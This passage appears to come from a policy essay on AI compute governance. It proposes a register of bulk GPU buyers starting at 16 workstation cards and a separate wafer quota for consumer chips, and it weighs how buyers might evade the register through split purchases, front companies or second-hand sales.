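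A register of buyers could start at purchases of 16 RTX PRO 5500s, the number that makes a covered cluster. ByteDance's order for hundreds of thousands would appear in it immediately, while someone buying one card for a home computer would not have to give a name. Manufacturers and distributors would have to combine their records, since a buyer could otherwise stay under the threshold at each of several shops. Matching the computing power of 10,000 H100s with unregistered lots of 15 would take more than 2,200 purchases. A determined government could arrange that through front companies, but each purchase would add to the risk of discovery. Buyers could also avoid the register by buying second-hand cards, unless dealers had to report bulk sales too.

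Consumer chips could also have their own wafer quota, large enough for normal sales of phones, laptops and gaming cards. Nvidia could still move dies from gaming cards to workstation cards within the quota, but it couldn't expand the exempt class without limit. Governments would have to divide the quota between phones and graphics cards, or companies would use most of it for the most profitable products. Governments could raise the quota each year if the register showed that households were buying the additional cards.
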